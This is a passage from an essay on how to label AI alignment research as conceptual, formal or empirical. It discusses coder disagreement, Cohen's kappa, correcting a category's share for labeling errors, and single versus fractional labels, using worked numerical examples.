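| Experiments with debaters | Empirical | Empirical | Empirical |
| ARC's paper on random networks | Mixed | Mixed | Empirical |
| *Patterning* | Empirical | Mixed | Empirical |
| Ji and colleagues' test on Pythia-1B | Empirical | Empirical | Conceptual |
| Safety case sketch | Conceptual | Conceptual | Conceptual |

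Only the debate experiments and the safety case sketch get the same label from every rule.

### Other sources of ambiguity

An agenda can also shift between conceptual and empirical work, so its label can depend on the year. ARC used to work on getting a model to report things it knows but doesn't reveal, such as that a burglar has tampered with the camera whose footage it predicts. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes this work as making philosophical sense but finds it hard to think of experiments to run on current models. ARC researchers later studied how to estimate the probability of rare outputs and found that methods that look inside a model could beat simple sampling. FAR.AI's *Low probability estimation* reports that they then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks, and the paper by Wu and colleagues adds experiments on those networks.

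Experiments also depend on conceptual work that few readers see. Before running a debate, Carro and colleagues had to work out what it would mean for a debate to correct a belief. They wrote a true and a false general view of each technology, then pairs of specific statements, so that anyone who held the false view would tend to accept the false statement in each pair. Jha and colleagues urge researchers to distinguish alignment as an ideal from the proxies that experiments measure. Someone has to argue that a proxy is good, and that argument may happen in meetings and drafts that are never published. A coder who reads only the abstract will label the whole project empirical.

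Agent foundations raises a different problem, because some of its researchers don't think it is quite mathematics or quite science. Alex Altair explains in the post *Agent foundations* that he wants to understand agents as things in the real world, but that his methods are almost exclusively mathematical. He reads mathematics books, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed an experiment, since the powerful agents he cares about don't exist yet and current models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand.

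One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that people and current AI models are both agents to some degree, so a theory that doesn't cover either is unlikely to be reliable for future systems. Another replied that Turing machines, information theory and many of Galileo's ideas began as this kind of thinking. The first commenter answered that the physical theories succeeded only because scientists later tested them. A follow-up post, *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, concludes from the discussion that the field's status isn't well settled.

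Altair's work counts as formal theory under the time rule. His theorems also count as formal theory under the evidence rule, but his larger conclusion, that the theorems will apply to real AI systems, rests on argument.

### Should the split be dropped?

Some researchers prefer other ways of dividing the field. Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that research is very hard to sort by its effects, because great research often links subfields in ways that become apparent only later. For instance, training on human feedback makes language models both more obedient and more capable. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust the purpose rule. As the shallow review's tags showed, Ngo's own axes are whether researchers study behaviour or cognition and how bad a case they prepare for.

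A long comment on his post proposes four axes:

- Gears-level or surface-level: whether the research explains an underlying mechanism or only records a pattern.
- Robust or fragile: whether a method has to work the first time or can improve after failures.
- Two-body or one-body: whether the research covers the human side of alignment as well as the AI.
- Precise or vague: whether it makes mathematical statements or informal ones.

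These axes show similarities that the usual split hides. ARC's proofs and Wang and Murfet's retraining experiments are both precise attempts to explain mechanisms, and neither deals much with people. Carro's experiments and the safety case sketch differ greatly in method, but both deal with the errors of human judges. These comparisons may well be more useful to someone choosing what to fund than knowing whether a project involved an experiment.

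The main reason to keep a rough split is that people check each kind of work differently, which is also the reason behind Carlsmith's classification. An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem. The definition of stability used the subclaims' conditional probabilities instead of their overall probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed this without needing an experiment.

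The split may also matter more as AI does more of the research. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, so human researchers could become more of a bottleneck. If he is right, it is useful to know roughly how many people can do conceptual research.

Other categories also have blurred boundaries. Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three groups by aim: shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. A commenter replied that most of what people call alignment research is training models to behave well, and didn't see how that fits any of the three.

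A rough split with a "mixed" category is enough to tell whether conceptual work is 5 or 50 percent of the field, but not whether it is 5 or 8 percent.

### How often two coders agree

Inter-rater agreement is how often two coders working separately give the same item the same label. Suppose two people each sort the same 100 papers:

| Invented figures | Coder B: conceptual | Coder B: not conceptual | Total |
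|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: conceptual | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Coder A: not conceptual | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 92 papers, which sounds excellent. But since both call nearly everything "not conceptual", they would agree on most papers even if they assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

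Two coders who each label 8 percent of papers conceptual at random will both choose "conceptual" 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 percent of the time, and both choose "not conceptual" 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64 percent of the time. They will therefore agree by chance on 85.28 percent of papers. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. If the coders actually agree on 92 percent of papers, kappa is (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.46. If half the papers were conceptual and the coders still agreed on 92 percent of all papers, kappa would be 0.84.

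Both coders would report a conceptual share of 8 percent, yet they agree on only four of the 12 papers that at least one of them called conceptual. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that two people mean the same thing by "conceptual". A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two coders who make the same mistakes will also score highly.

### Why a small category is easily overstated

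Suppose that 100 of 2,000 papers, or 5 percent, are conceptual. A coder correctly identifies 80 percent of these and wrongly labels 5 percent of the other 1,900 as conceptual. The coder therefore counts 80 papers correctly and 95 wrongly, for an estimate of 175 papers, or 8.75 percent, more than half of which are mislabeled.

The coder's sensitivity is the fraction of conceptual papers that get the right label, here 0.80. The specificity is the fraction of the other papers that the coder correctly leaves out, here 0.95. The observed share is made up of correct and mistaken labels:

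observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, the 5 percent we started with.

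If 20 percent of papers were conceptual, the same coder would report the correct share, because the missed papers and the false additions would cancel out. If the true share were 50 percent, the coder would report 42.5 percent. The same error rates inflate the share of a small category and shrink the share of a large one.

The correction requires measured error rates, and a small error in the specificity changes the corrected share a lot. Checking 200 non-conceptual papers would typically measure specificity only to within about three percentage points. A specificity of 0.98 would give a corrected share of 8.7 percent, while 0.92 would give 1.0 percent. At 0.90 the formula gives a negative share, a sign that the error rates don't fit the sample.

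Silva's finding that 1.7 percent of safety papers are about agent foundations is just as sensitive to labeling errors. If the model that labeled the papers missed a fifth of those about agent foundations and wrongly included 1 percent of the others, the true share would be 0.9 percent.

The correction accounts for mistakes but not ambiguity, because it needs a right answer to compare with the coder's label. Two careful coders could label the paper by Wu and colleagues differently without either being wrong.

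### One label, several labels or fractions

Coders can give a mixed project several labels, or divide its credit between categories in proportion to the work. The table below divides the credit for each of the four projects. The percentages are invented, and each whole agenda is treated as one project of equal size.

| Project | Argument | Proof | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 10% | 40% | 50% |
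| ARC's explanations | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Singular learning theory in training | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Safety cases | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 35% | 30% | 35% |

If each project gets only one label, ARC's work is formal, singular learning theory is empirical, safety cases are conceptual, and debate could go either way. A system with multiple labels could give a project one label for every kind of work that makes up at least a fifth of it.

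| Method | Conceptual, narrow sense | Conceptual, wide sense | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, debate counted as empirical | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Single label, debate counted as formal | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Multiple labels | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Fractional credit | 35% | 65% | 35% |

These projects are unusually mixed, so their shares shouldn't be generalized to the field, but they do show how the labeling method affects the result. With single labels, the result depends on one close decision about how to classify debate. Multiple labels avoid that decision, but the wide conceptual and empirical shares then add up to 175 percent, and a project with a little theory counts as much as one that is entirely theory. Multiple labels are therefore suited to finding every project that involves some conceptual work, but they don't measure how much of that work there is.

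Fractional credit is the only one of the three methods that estimates effort, and its shares add up to 100 percent, but the fractions are usually guesses. Researchers could improve them by recording their time, though they would still have to decide whether an afternoon spent planning an experiment counts as argument.

The choice between single labels and fractional credit matters even where most projects are clearly empirical. Take a field of 100 full-time researchers in which five conceptual researchers spend 80 percent of their time on conceptual work and the other 95 spend 5 percent. Single labels give a conceptual share of 5 percent. Fractional credit gives 4 full-time equivalents from the first group and 4.75 from the second, or 8.75 percent. The careless coder's figure was also 8.75 percent, but here it is correct, and lowering it to 5 percent would leave out conceptual work that people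 did.
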